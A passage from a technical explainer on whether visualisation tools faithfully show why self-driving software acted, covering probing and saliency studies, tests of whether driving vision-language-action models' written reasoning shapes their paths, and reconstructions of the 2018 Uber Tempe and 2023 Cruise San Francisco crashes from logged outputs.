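The only controlled comparison in the table did not involve engineers or driving software. Sun and colleagues asked experts about accuracy and efficiency, and the average ratings were 20.5 and 19.7 out of 25. These were opinions given just after a 20-minute tutorial and a 15-minute demonstration of the two cases. The experts did not diagnose the same faults with another tool for comparison.

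A handful of experts can identify a missing feature or a confusing chart, but they can't provide a reliable estimate of accuracy. Suppose engineers name the right module in 50% of cases with their usual tools and 70% with a new viewer. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, a study would need about 90 independent diagnoses in each group:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.3) / 0.2² ≈ 90

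Each engineer could diagnose several faults, though results from the same person are not fully independent. The researchers would also need to know the true cause of each fault, which they could ensure by inserting the faults themselves.

### When a picture supports the wrong explanation

Sun and colleagues' junction case shows how a clear picture could make an engineer more confident in a mistaken theory. The experts at the workshop opened another plot and saw that the software had measured the other road user's speed at more than 7 m/s, unusually fast for something approaching a junction. They pointed out that if the measurement was right, the prediction module should have been more cautious, but if it was wrong, the fault lay in perception. The mistaken forecast would look the same in both cases. The viewer also helped to correct the first explanation by letting the experts check the speed.

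Two results from earlier sections make the objection more plausible. In *PiP*, 25 people could hardly tell simulated traffic from real traffic. In the Volvo mining truck case, an AI agent that knew the reporter's mistaken theory produced three explanations, all of which followed that theory. Neither result measures how often engineers using a viewer make such mistakes.

A search can mislead an engineer by returning only cases that fit a theory. Suppose a search for late braking near cyclists returns ten clips, eight of them recorded at dusk. If 80% of all the fleet's encounters with cyclists also happened at dusk, late braking was no more likely at dusk than at other times, and the clips don't suggest that poor light is the cause. The engineer also has to look at encounters in which the vehicle braked on time.

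Before opening the viewer, an engineer can write down what the log should contain if their theory is wrong. A colleague can examine the same clip without hearing the theory. If the two still disagree about the junction case, they can correct the measured speed, re-run the prediction module and see whether it still forecasts a left turn.

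## When one neural network does the driving

An engineer who doubts a forecast in a modular stack can correct the measured speed and rerun the prediction module, because that module reads the speed from a message. In an end-to-end model, the displayed speed may be a number that no other part of the network uses, in which case correcting it would change only the display.

Anyone who uses a viewer to explain what a vehicle did relies on an inference with three steps:

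1. The software computed this output.
2. The vehicle's action depended on it.
3. The output therefore helps to explain the action.

A log can show that the software computed an output, but not that the action depended on it. In a modular stack, the connections between the programs provide much of that evidence. If the planner receives lists of objects and obstacle points but no camera images, a pedestrian can affect the plan only through those lists. This evidence is imperfect, since the planner may have discarded the pedestrian's bounding box because of its low score, or the vehicle may have been stopping for a red light anyway. But engineers can test the link by re-running the planner with the pedestrian removed from the lists.

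### Two networks, one box

Suppose two vehicles, each driven by a single neural network, approach a pedestrian on a crossing. Both screens show the same box around her, and both vehicles slow down. Each network first turns the camera images into a long list of numbers, called features, and then computes a box and a path. With h for the features:

Network A: box = g(h), path = f(box)

Network B: box = g(h), path = f(h)

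Network A plans its path from the box. Network B has one branch that produces a box for the screen and another that produces the path without using the box. The path branch may have learned to slow down for the crossing's white stripes, because most pedestrians in the road during training were on crossings.

On this street, nobody could tell the networks apart by watching. On a street without a crossing, Network B would draw a correct box around a pedestrian and drive towards her at full speed. An engineer who trusted the display would rule out perception and look for a mistake in how the planner handles detected pedestrians, and more accurate boxes wouldn't help.

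Comparing boxes and paths over thousands of drives would not show whether the boxes affect the paths, because the two can vary together without one causing the other. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) treats this as a problem of common causes, since weather, road layout and traffic density influence both what the network perceives and what it plans.

Many real networks combine the two designs, so that path = f(box, h). The path may then depend on the box a lot, a little or not at all, and a diagram of the network won't show which.

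A display is faithful if the output it draws influenced the vehicle's action in the way the display suggests. Influence alone is not enough, because an output can affect the path for reasons unrelated to its apparent meaning, as one of the experiments below showed.

### UniAD

Early end-to-end networks often turned images into steering without any intermediate output that an engineer could read. UniAD, a research system presented in 2023 by a team led from Shanghai AI Laboratory, kept recognisable stages inside one trainable network. In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) count it among the systems that pioneered this kind of planning.

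UniAD has parts for tracking, mapping, forecasting, future occupancy and planning, which pass each other learned vectors instead of boxes and lines. Engineers can decode these vectors into boxes, lanes and forecasts for display. The planning part starts from a vector for the ego vehicle, which the forecasting part has already combined with information about other road users. It also uses the overhead feature map directly, so it can respond to something that has no box. A final step moves the path away from cells that the network predicts will be occupied.

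The occupancy grid and a pedestrian's box therefore deserve different amounts of trust, even when they show the same moment. The software uses the grid explicitly to calculate the final path, so an engineer could change one cell and recalculate. The box is decoded from a vector that later parts of the network also use. If the decoding is poor, the box may be wrong while the plan is right, or the reverse.

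### What engineers can draw from inside a network

| What the viewer draws | Where it comes from | Its link to the path |
|---|---|---|
| Planner input | A value that the planning part reads | Direct, though the planner may give it little weight |
| Side output | A branch trained for display or to guide learning | Shared features only |
| Probe | A small model that researchers fit afterwards | Unknown until someone alters the features and checks the path |
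| Attention or saliency map | The network's internal weights or gradients | Partial and easy to misread |
| Written reasoning | Text that the network generates, usually before the path | Depends on the design and the training |

Network B's box is a side output from a detection branch. Adding such a branch often improves driving, because training a network to find pedestrians also improves the features that the path branch uses. The improvement is therefore not evidence that the vehicle's path depends on the boxes.

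A probe instead tests whether the network holds a piece of information at all. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal values of three driving models to predict which of 64 grid cells a nearby vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later. A classifier might succeed just because the answer is easy to work out from the input, so the researchers trained others on the raw input and counted only the improvement over those.

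Using probes, the researchers found a pattern before simulated collisions that collision statistics would not show: the signal for the vehicle about to be hit became clearly concentrated near the ego vehicle only in the last second. They saw this in a model trained to imitate human drivers and in one trained by trial and error, although the second gave them far fewer collisions to examine.

Even an accurate probe can decode information that the planner ignores. Jeon and colleagues therefore altered the network. A linear probe has a direction, w, for each cell of the grid. Adding a multiple of that direction to the features of a nearby vehicle makes the network represent the vehicle as heading for that cell:

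new features = old features + α × (average of w over the forecast times)

They then used a second set of probes to decode the ego vehicle's plan. The plan changed in 36 of 59 cases for the imitation model, 37 of 58 for the trial-and-error model and 40 of 64 for a third model, which forecasts traffic. Some of these changes corrected a mistaken forecast, and the plan often moved back towards a sensible path.

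That is much better evidence than a probe alone, but the models read lists of objects rather than camera images, and the result is a plan decoded by a probe, not a change in how a vehicle drove. To interpret a rate of about 60%, an engineer would also want to know how often a random change of the same size alters the decoded plan.

Attention maps are easier to produce. Many networks assign a weight to each image patch when they combine information, and a viewer can draw these weights as a heat map. A bright patch contributed to the calculation at that layer, but the map doesn't show what information the patch contributed or whether later layers discarded it.

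A saliency map instead shows how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly:

saliency of pixel i = |∂(output) / ∂(pixel i)|

A map of how small changes to each pixel affect the network's output can leave out the most important object. If the network has already commanded maximum braking for a pedestrian, a small change to her pixels makes no difference to the output, so she appears dark on the map, even though removing her completely would release the brakes.

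Saliency maps can also look convincing without reflecting what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, and some popular methods still produced much the same picture. Those methods were largely tracing edges in the image. Kim and Canny (2017) addressed a similar problem in a steering network by masking each region its attention map highlighted and keeping only the regions whose removal changed the predicted steering.

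### What the developers have published

NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a vision-language-action model, a network that takes in images and text and produces both text and a driving path. It works in three stages:

1. An encoder turns camera images and the vehicle's recent motion into tokens, the units that a language model processes.
2. A language model writes a short reason for the next manoeuvre, such as slowing for a stopped car.
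3. A second network, the action expert, turns random noise into a path of 64 accelerations and curvatures, spaced a tenth of a second apart.

The action expert takes as input the language model's internal values for the text, the images and the vehicle's motion. In the notation above, path = f(text, h). The text can affect the path, but the images can also provide all the information required to produce it.

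To label the training data, human annotators or a language model first list possible causes from the two seconds before a decision. They then identify the decision from what the recorded driver did in the next six seconds and write a sentence connecting the two. The driving model therefore learns to write an observer's account of why a human driver acted, which may differ from the driver's real reason.

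NVIDIA also rewarded the model for consistency in a later training stage. A set of rules converts the path into simple actions, such as "gentle decelerate", and compares them with the behaviour described in the text. The reward is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. With this and other rewards, consistency rose by 37%. The text and the path can still match because both follow from the same images.

Training Alpamayo on reasoning improved its driving predictions. On difficult scenes, the best of six predicted paths was off by an average of 0.868 metres over six seconds, compared with 0.994 metres for a version trained only on paths. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) calls reasoning "functional" if it improves performance and "faithful" if it reflects how the model chose its action. The accuracy figures are evidence that Alpamayo's reasoning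 is functional, but not that it is faithful.

Alpamayo's output format also affects how a viewer should display it. According to *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026), the model can generate several reasoning texts, each with its own path. A viewer that put the first text beside the path the vehicle followed could pair an explanation with the wrong manoeuvre. In November, NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) introduced Alpamayo 2 Edge, a smaller model that writes reasoning only when needed. During routine driving, its log may contain a path and no text.

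Waymo's research model EMMA writes a four-part rationale before it outputs a path, as Nguyen and colleagues describe. The company's main driving model, as Waymo described it in 2025, combines the two designs in the thought experiment, because its components pass learned features to one another and it also outputs explicit objects. If a separate check uses those objects and can reject a path, they affect the driving even when the part that proposes paths ignores them. A display should show whether the check intervened.

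In 2024, the British developer Wayve presented LINGO-2, which comments on its driving in plain language and can follow spoken-style instructions. Wayve acknowledged at the time that researchers still had to measure how well the explanations matched the decisions. In a conference talk in October 2025, Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy argued that the lack of separate modules isn't a major obstacle to debugging because the same network can also produce outputs that people can interpret, such as occupancy and language. Engineers at both companies therefore have outputs to inspect, but these descriptions don't establish that the steering depends on them.

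In some designs, the planned path cannot depend on the text the model produces. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey, explains that certain models generate the text and the path from the same visual features, with no connection from one to the other. They are designed this way because long texts take too much time to generate while driving. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) gives OmniDrive as an example. Its text may be accurate, but editing that text cannot change the vehicle's path.

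### How to test whether a display is faithful

The thought experiment suggests which tests can distinguish the two networks:

| Change | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the box but keep the image | Stops slowing | Still slows |
| Move the box from the crossing to the pavement | Stops slowing | Still slows |
| Remove the pedestrian from the image | Box disappears; stops slowing | Box disappears; still slows for the stripes |
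| Remove the stripes from the image | Still slows | Box remains; stops slowing |

Altering an output tests whether the path depends on it, while editing the scene tests whether the output and the path respond to the real cause. A scene edit alone can be misleading. If Network B's path branch had learned to recognise pedestrians properly, removing the pedestrian from the scene would change both the box and the path, even though the path would still not depend on the box.

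The engineer should predict the result before each test. If deleting a box changes the path, the box has some influence, but the display is faithful only if the path changes in the right way. For example, deleting a pedestrian's box should make the vehicle slow down less, not swerve.

Any edit can also disturb a network simply by being unusual. Manalu and colleagues dealt with this by rewording each model's reasoning without changing its meaning, then subtracting the effect of the rewording:

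effect of meaning = change after altering the meaning − change after rewording

If a false sentence moves the path by 0.9 metres on average and a harmless paraphrase moves it by 0.3 metres, the change in meaning accounts for the other 0.6 metres. As another safeguard, Nguyen and colleagues extracted each model's own text and put it back through their editing procedure, which changed the path by exactly zero in all 24 experiments.

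A negative result needs care as well, because the vehicle may have had another sufficient reason to stop.

### Do models follow their own written reasoning?

Manalu and colleagues tested four publicly available models. They kept the images fixed, edited the reasoning and measured how far the path moved. For comparison, they also measured how far it moved when they blanked the cameras. This table gives the effect of each edit, minus the effect of a paraphrase, as a share of the change caused by blanking the cameras. ORION's results come from 799 scenes and the others from 349.

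| Model | Text deleted | Text replaced with dots | Decision rewritten | Decision from another scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 26% | 17% | 10% | 4% |
| ORION | 7% | 8% | −1% | 1% |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 7% | 1% | 15% | 2% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0% | 3% | 19% | 14% |

The presence of ordinary text affected AutoVLA and ORION more than its meaning did, whereas Alpamayo 1.5 responded to the meaning. Rewriting Alpamayo 1.5's decision moved the end of the path by about two metres on average, more than half the width of a lane, so a 19% effect is not negligible.

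The first column shows, however, that deleting Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning moved the path barely more than rewording it did. False text could push the model off course, but the model's own text seems to have added little to what it already got from the images. So an engineer who finds a sensible sentence beside a sensible path can't conclude that the sentence produced the path.

The researchers also took objects that each model's reasoning had named as important, erased them from the images along with their shadows and reflections, and ran the models again. They erased 157 objects for Alpamayo 1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA. The new texts no longer mentioned the erased objects, but the paths did not always follow the new texts. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5's text first gave a stopped truck on the left as the reason to nudge right. With the truck erased, the text changed to nudging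 left for a vehicle entering from the right, but the path stayed about the same.

Nguyen and colleagues, at Uber AV Labs, tested ORION and the two Alpamayo models in the CARLA driving simulator. They first compared each model's text with its driving. ORION looked best, with 74% to 100% agreement depending on the situation and distance. Agreement for Alpamayo 1.5 fell to 13% when it approached a car blocking the road, largely because it slowed down early and kept generating instructions to slow down after it had almost stopped.

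Then they replaced the text. On an empty road, they gave ORION a text it had written earlier while braking, followed by two corrupted versions:

| Text given to ORION | Steps with a shorter predicted path | Average change in distance after 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Its own braking text | 81.9% | −0.44 m |
| The same words in random order | 81.4% | −0.43 m |
| The word "depicts", repeated | 90.4% | −0.85 m |

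ORION's text clearly influenced the path it planned, but the meaning of the text did not. A visualisation tool that showed the text about braking as the reason for braking would misrepresent how the model chose its path, even though deleting the text could change that path.

Alpamayo 1.5 behaved differently. A false text about a pedestrian reduced the distance the model planned to cover in two seconds by 0.35 metres, and one about a car reduced it by 0.39 metres. A text calling for acceleration increased the distance by 0.08 metres. When the researchers kept inserting the false car into the text, the vehicle travelled 20 metres less in 5.9 seconds. These effects are probably larger than they would be on real roads, because NVIDIA trained the model on real images and it gets less information from unfamiliar simulated ones.

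The two studies agree about ORION and Alpamayo 1.5, although they used different scenes and edits. They also found Alpamayo-R1 less sensitive to meaning than Alpamayo 1.5. The newer model had extra training that rewarded consistency, which the released version of Alpamayo-R1 had not received. But Nguyen and colleagues report that Alpamayo 1.5 also has a stronger language model and more training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

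### Why agreement between text and path is weak evidence

AutoVLA looks trustworthy on a simpler test, in which Manalu and colleagues checked whether the path ended on the side that the text had named. It did in 187 of 202 scenes on one dataset and 66 of 74 on another. For Alpamayo 1.5, it did in only 71 of 155, about what chance would produce. Part of this gap may come from the measure, because a vehicle that nudges left on a right-hand bend still ends up to the right of where it started.

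Even so, AutoVLA and ORION had the best agreement between text and driving in their respective tests, and both responded weakly to the text's meaning. A text can match the driving because the network is good at describing what it is about to do anyway.

Foutter and colleagues make the same point formally. They divide an explanation into a description of the scene, a justification, a decision and a path, and check five links between these parts, including whether the description fits the image and whether the path carries out the justification. A faithful explanation must pass all five checks, but one that passes may still be unfaithful, because the network may have computed the path without using the text.

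Failing the checks is more informative than passing them. Foutter and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro judge models on about 20,000 German driving scenes. After basic training, only 27.7% of one model's explanations passed all five checks. Further training for accurate paths alone raised this to 43.4%. Adding a reward for consistency raised it to 61.4% but made the paths about 4% less accurate.

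They also tested unusual hazards by adding fires, falling cyclists and oncoming vehicles to 66 images. The model trained for consistency responded appropriately in both text and path in 7.6% of scenes (about five), compared with 4.6% (about three) for Alpamayo 1.5. Both models usually failed, and the difference is too small to show much about which is better. In one image with a cyclist, Alpamayo 1.5 generated text saying it would yield, then steered without slowing.

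Some researchers want to run consistency checks while the vehicle is driving. According to *Drive the Thoughts* (2026), one difficulty is that the text refers to things in the scene, while the path is a list of coordinates. To check whether a path yields to a cyclist, a monitor also needs to know where the cyclist is and where she is going, so it too depends on perception.

### A rule between the facts and the path

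Developers can make a system's driving depend on its explanation instead of hoping that the network will use it. In *Seeing Is Not Steering*, Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues (2026) left an end-to-end planner unchanged and added a vision-language model that wrote a sheet of facts about each scene. The sheet included the colour of the traffic light, the free width on each side and the distance to the first required stop.

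Five rules then removed any of the planner's 32 candidate paths that contradicted the sheet, for instance by crossing the stop line at a red light or coming within half a metre of a road user. The planner chose the highest-ranked path from the rest. Every change to its choice could therefore be traced to a specific fact and rule, which a visualisation tool could show beside the rejected path.

The harder question was whether the facts improved the driving. Changing a path might help just because the planner's first choice was bad in difficult scenes, whatever the reason for the change. The researchers therefore compared the rules with a control that switched to the next-best path in the same frames without using any facts. The differences are in points on a driving score with a maximum of 100, which was 41.2 for the planner alone:

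| Comparison | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rules, compared with no rules | +2.4 | 0.1 to 4.7 |
| Rules, compared with rules using another scene's facts | +3.5 | 1.0 to 5.9 |
| Rules, compared with the control | +2.0 | −0.1 to 4.2 |
| Rules with perfectly accurate facts, compared with their own control | +3.6 | 1.7 to 5.6 |

Accurate facts helped, but the result for the model's own facts could be due to chance. The model's stated fact matched the simulator in only 40% of the 1,221 frames where the rules changed the path. A missed red light caused no change to the path, so a list of interventions would not show it.

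Jain and colleagues also gave the facts to a small network that ranked the candidate paths. When they removed the facts, its choice changed in more than a third of frames, so the facts influenced it. But its chosen path agreed with the fact sheet in only about half of the frames, and the facts didn't improve its driving score. Nobody could tell which fact had affected which choice. The researchers call this ranking network a weak baseline, so a better design might use the facts well.

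### Should developers keep interfaces that people can read?

The first argument against hand-made interfaces is that they lose information. A list of boxes and velocities has no field for a driver's hand signal or a pedestrian's glance. The fact sheet in *Seeing Is Not Steering* has the same limitation, because a hazard that fits none of its categories cannot trigger a rule. *Alpamayo-R1* presents the removal of these interfaces as an advantage of end-to-end models, because developers can then train the whole system for good driving.

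Developers can add more fields, but only for things they have thought of. They can also pass the learned features to the planner along with the boxes, which preserves information that the boxes leave out but lets the planner ignore the boxes. A narrow interface guarantees that the path depends on what the screen shows, because the planner receives nothing else. Widening the interface to improve the driving weakens that guarantee.

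People who favour readable interfaces for safety reasons point out that an engineer can replace one module's output to find where a failure could have been prevented, and that an auditor can compare a stated reason with a map. Shaw and colleagues give this ease of inspection as one reason for reviewing only modular systems. Readable reasons can be false, as they were in more than half of the interventions that Jain and colleagues examined, but an auditor could find those errors because each reason referred to something the auditor could check. ORION's braking text does not allow such a check, because its meaning did not affect the path.

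Others argue that none of this is necessary if the vehicle drives well in enough tests. Passengers and pedestrians are affected by what the vehicle does, not by how it represents them. For common events, this is persuasive. For rare ones, the amount of driving needed becomes a problem. Suppose human drivers are involved in about one death per 100 million miles. If a vehicle were only as safe as that, the chance of driving m million miles without a death would be:

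e^(−m/100)

This falls to 5% at about 300 million miles. A fleet would have to drive that far without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was safer. Strictly speaking, the mileage count would restart with each new version of the network.

Simulation makes behavioural testing much more powerful, and it can show that a model is driving for bad reasons without anyone looking inside the network. Jeon and colleagues removed other vehicles at random from 10,000 simulated scenes. When all the other vehicles were gone, the models left the road more often and made worse progress, although driving should have become easier. The models had apparently learned to rely on the presence of traffic. Testers still have to think of the right change to make. Using both methods helps with this, because the probes that showed late recognition before collisions also suggested where to look next.

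The case for a readable interface is therefore strongest when the software has to use it, either to plan the path or to reject a bad one. A box that is displayed but not used by the software adds nothing to safety and may waste investigators' time. Viewing tools could reduce that risk by labelling each output as "read by the planner", "side output" or "fitted afterwards", and linking the label to the latest test in which someone altered the output and measured the path. Like the influence pictures for forecasts, the label would have to expire whenever developers retrained the network.

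## Two crashes reconstructed from recorded outputs

Investigators have published detailed timelines of two crashes that camera footage alone does not explain. They built the timelines from what the vehicles' self-driving software recorded. In both vehicles, the software had separate stages for perception, prediction and planning, so the investigators could trace how it handled each pedestrian from one stage to the next.

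### Tempe, March 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a test vehicle run by Uber's self-driving unit hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a street outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle, a modified Volvo XC90, had been driving itself for about 19 minutes. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency, but she was looking down towards her phone.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents, led the inquiry. In its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. Uber's poor management of safety risks was among the contributing factors it listed.

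Uber gave the investigators its recorded data and, at their request, a playback of the sensor and vehicle data from the moments before the crash. The investigators used the sensor outputs to build a timeline, which first appeared in NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*. The version here is shortened from the final timeline. Each class and path stayed the same until the next entry.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Class | Predicted path | Response to her |
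|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (from radar) | None | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (from lidar, as are all later classes) | Static | None |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Static | None |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the Volvo | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and along the left lane | None |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Static | None |
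| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Static, partly in the Volvo's way | Plan to steer around her to the right |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the Volvo's lane | Steering plan no longer possible; software holds back braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the Volvo's lane | Alarm sounds; software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | – | Operator takes the steering wheel |

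The speed column shows the Volvo already slowing 1.5 seconds before impact. The software had planned this slowdown 3.6 seconds before impact because the route turned right at the next junction, not in response to the pedestrian.

### Why the forecast kept returning to "static"

The prediction software gave each object a goal that depended on its class. It normally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. An object classed as "other" had no goal, so the software treated its current position as permanent and ignored it unless it was directly in the Volvo's path.

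The software also used an object's earlier positions to forecast its path, but it stopped using them whenever it reclassified the object. After most of the changes in the table, it had only one position for the woman and no evidence that she was walking, so it forecast that she would stay where she was.

When a label lasted long enough, the software did predict that she would move, but in the wrong direction. From 2.5 to 1.5 seconds before impact, it classed her continuously as a bicycle and had a history of her positions. It still forecast that she would travel along the left lane, because that was the goal it assigned to bicycles. Keeping her earlier positions might therefore not have been enough to correct the forecast.

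Classifying the person as a pedestrian would not have guaranteed a correct forecast either, because the software did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road when they were away from a crosswalk. It could still forecast a crossing from a pedestrian's measured movement, but only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian, and in this case it never made that classification.

### The second without braking

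The software did not forecast that she would be in the Volvo's lane until 1.2 seconds before impact. By then, avoiding her required more than Uber allowed the software to do. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or changing the braking force faster than 5 m/s³.

In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second, which Uber called "action suppression". During that second, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator had a chance to take over. Uber introduced the delay because it was worried that false alarms would make the vehicle brake or swerve violently. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began.

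After the delay, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed if that could still prevent the collision. If it couldn't, the software would sound an alarm and slow down gradually rather than brake hard to make the collision less severe.

A rough calculation shows what the delay may have cost. The recorded speeds put the Volvo about 22.3 metres from the point of impact when the delay began, travelling at 19.3 m/s. With constant braking at 7 m/s² from that moment, its speed at impact would have been:

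√(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22.3) ≈ 7.8 m/s

That is about 17 mph instead of 39. The real difference would have been smaller because brakes take time to build up force, and Uber limited the increase in braking to 5 m/s² in the first second. But even when it was too late to avoid her, braking could have made the impact less severe.

Because of a slight communication delay, the NTSB could not tell from the log whether the gradual slowdown had begun before the operator took the wheel.

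### What the boxes and the video left out

A viewer that drew only the current bounding boxes would have shown an object crossing the road towards the Volvo's lane for more than five seconds. An engineer could reasonably have concluded that perception had worked and that the planner had failed to respond to the pedestrian. To see the real fault, the engineer would have needed plots over time of the class the software assigned her, her predicted path and the earlier positions available to the prediction software.

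Adding a trail behind the box could have made the display more misleading. The trail would have joined the detections into a clear line across the road, although the prediction software was no longer using most of those positions.

The forward-facing video alone could also easily mislead someone into thinking that nobody could have seen the woman in time. She appears in it, shoes first, only about two seconds before impact, 3.6 seconds after the radar detected her. Investigators who visited the street at the same time of night found that visibility was considerably better than the recording suggested. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

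A third view came from a camera facing the operator, which showed where she was looking. Perception and planning logs could not contain this information. She looked down six seconds before impact and did not look up for five seconds. While the vehicle was moving on public roads that evening, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the same spot.

### Uber's test with later software

Uber changed the software after the crash. The new version kept an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object, and it could predict that a pedestrian would cross the road outside a crosswalk. Uber also removed the one-second delay and raised, from 5 to 20 m/s³, the limit on how quickly braking could change.

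When investigators asked what difference the changes would have made, Uber ran a September 2018 version of its software on the sensor data from the crash. According to the NTSB, Uber reported that this version correctly classed the woman as a pedestrian when she was about 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. It predicted that she would cross the Volvo's path and started braking more than four seconds before that impact.

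Uber's conclusion that this would have prevented the crash is plausible. The Volvo was about 74 metres from the point of impact 3.9 seconds beforehand, travelling at 20 m/s. To stop within that distance, it needed an average deceleration of:

20² / (2 × 74) ≈ 2.7 m/s²

This is well below the limit of 7 m/s². The conclusion also depends mainly on when the software first responded, which re-simulation on recorded data can test fairly well.

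However, Uber was testing its own software, and the investigators relayed the result without saying that they had repeated the test. The September version also contained other changes, so the test cannot show which changes mattered. The new forecasting rules do not explain why the software now recognised her as a pedestrian, so perception had probably improved too.

Volvo separately simulated its factory-fitted emergency braking, which was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The simulation covered 20 combinations of the woman's walking speed and direction. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulated sensors worked perfectly, which is optimistic for a dark street.

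### San Francisco, October 2023

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian who was crossing against the signal in San Francisco. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car hit her, stopped for less than a tenth of a second, and then drove about 20 feet (6 metres) with her trapped underneath. She was seriously injured, and the Nissan's driver fled.

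Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to find the technical causes. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, working for Cruise and its owner General Motors, examined what Cruise had told officials and journalists. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with the California Public Utilities Commission.

Exponent's investigators spent several days at Cruise, where they went through the perception, prediction and planning data frame by frame in Webviz, Cruise's own viewer. They used several layouts for different parts of the analysis. This timeline combines their main findings, with zero as the moment when the Cruise car hit the pedestrian:

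| Time (s) | On the street | In the Cruise car's software |
|---|---|---|
| −2.9 | Nissan hits the pedestrian at 21.7 mph | Tracks both correctly; expects neither to enter its lane |
| −1.17 | Pedestrian separates from the Nissan | Class and track have become intermittent |
| −0.78 | Pedestrian lands in the Cruise car's lane | Last moment at which a braking command could have prevented contact |
| −0.3 | Pedestrian is on the road ahead | Last correct classification |
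| −0.25 | Car starts to brake and steer right | Responds to occupied space ahead |
| 0 | Car hits the pedestrian at 18.6 mph | Detects a collision but places it at the car's side |
| 1.78 | Car stops | Does not accept this as a place to stay |
| 1.83 | Car moves again | Carries out a pullover |
| 5.8 | Car is dragging the pedestrian | Detects a mismatch in wheel rotation and orders an immediate stop |
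| 8.8 | Car reaches its final position | – |

The software tracked the pedestrian well until the Nissan hit her. It first detected her 38.3 seconds before the self-driving car's own collision and kept her under a single track number as she crossed one street, waited at a corner and started across the next.

As the Nissan approached, the paths that the Cruise car's software predicted for the Nissan and the pedestrian became consistent with a collision between them. The planner checked only whether either path conflicted with the Cruise car's own, and neither did. A viewer that drew both predicted paths would have shown the danger in the next lane, even though the planner did not account for it. In the seconds after the Nissan hit the pedestrian, the Cruise car sped up from 17.6 to 19.1 mph.

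Exponent concluded that the first impact may have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan's collision. It also compared the car with a human driver, who would typically need two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night and another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to brake from this speed. The total is at least 3.1 seconds, and only 2.9 were available.

### How a lost track led to the pullover

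After a collision, Cruise's software used its most recent object tracks to determine which part of the car had been hit. The pedestrian was lying on the road close to the car, so the lidar sensors that supplied those tracks could now detect only one raised leg, which was bent outwards towards the next lane. Because the detections were inconsistent, her track did not match her real position, and the software identified the collision as a side impact.

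A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop. For the supposed side collision, the software chose the milder response of pulling over in the outermost lane.

The car was already in the outermost lane, so it could have stayed there. But the map had the wrong label for the edge of that lane, and the software did not classify the car's position as an acceptable place to stop. Exponent calls the mistaken detection of a side impact the root cause of the second movement and the map error a contributing factor.

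The pedestrian's changing classification did not affect this decision. When choosing a response to a collision, Cruise's software treated everything except motor vehicles and other large objects as a vulnerable road user. An engineer who remembered Tempe might have blamed the changing classification, which was a real error, and missed the position error that triggered the pullover.

The car stopped because the pedestrian's body resisted its movement, which made the left rear wheel turn differently from the others. The software treated this as a malfunction, not as a sign of someone underneath, and ordered an immediate stop. According to Quinn Emanuel, Cruise's chief executive reportedly told colleagues the next day that the car could otherwise have travelled up to 100 feet (30 metres) looking for a place to pull over.

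The software briefly detected the pedestrian's legs under the car but did not classify or track them. A display of tracked objects would therefore have shown the car pulling forward with no pedestrian in its way, even though the left-side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout. In Tempe, by contrast, the sensors had detected the pedestrian well before she appeared on video.

### What the published analysis leaves out

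Readers of the public version of Exponent's report cannot see most of the displays that support its account of the collision. Cruise blacked out most of the two sections on the moments just before and just after its car hit the pedestrian, including their titles in the table of contents. Readers learn that the software had her position wrong, but not where it had placed her.

Legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith notes in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that Cruise concealed even the number of cameras on the car. Cruise described the omitted material as confidential business information. Smith argues that hiding such details made the company look less trustworthy, whatever their value to competitors.

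Exponent also acknowledged that it relied on data and documents from Cruise, could not guarantee that they were accurate or complete, and did not have time to evaluate every relevant part of the software. Cruise later noted that Exponent's findings were consistent with Cruise's internal analysis. Exponent had reviewed that analysis during its investigation, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent inquiries would be.

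### How Cruise learned that the car had moved

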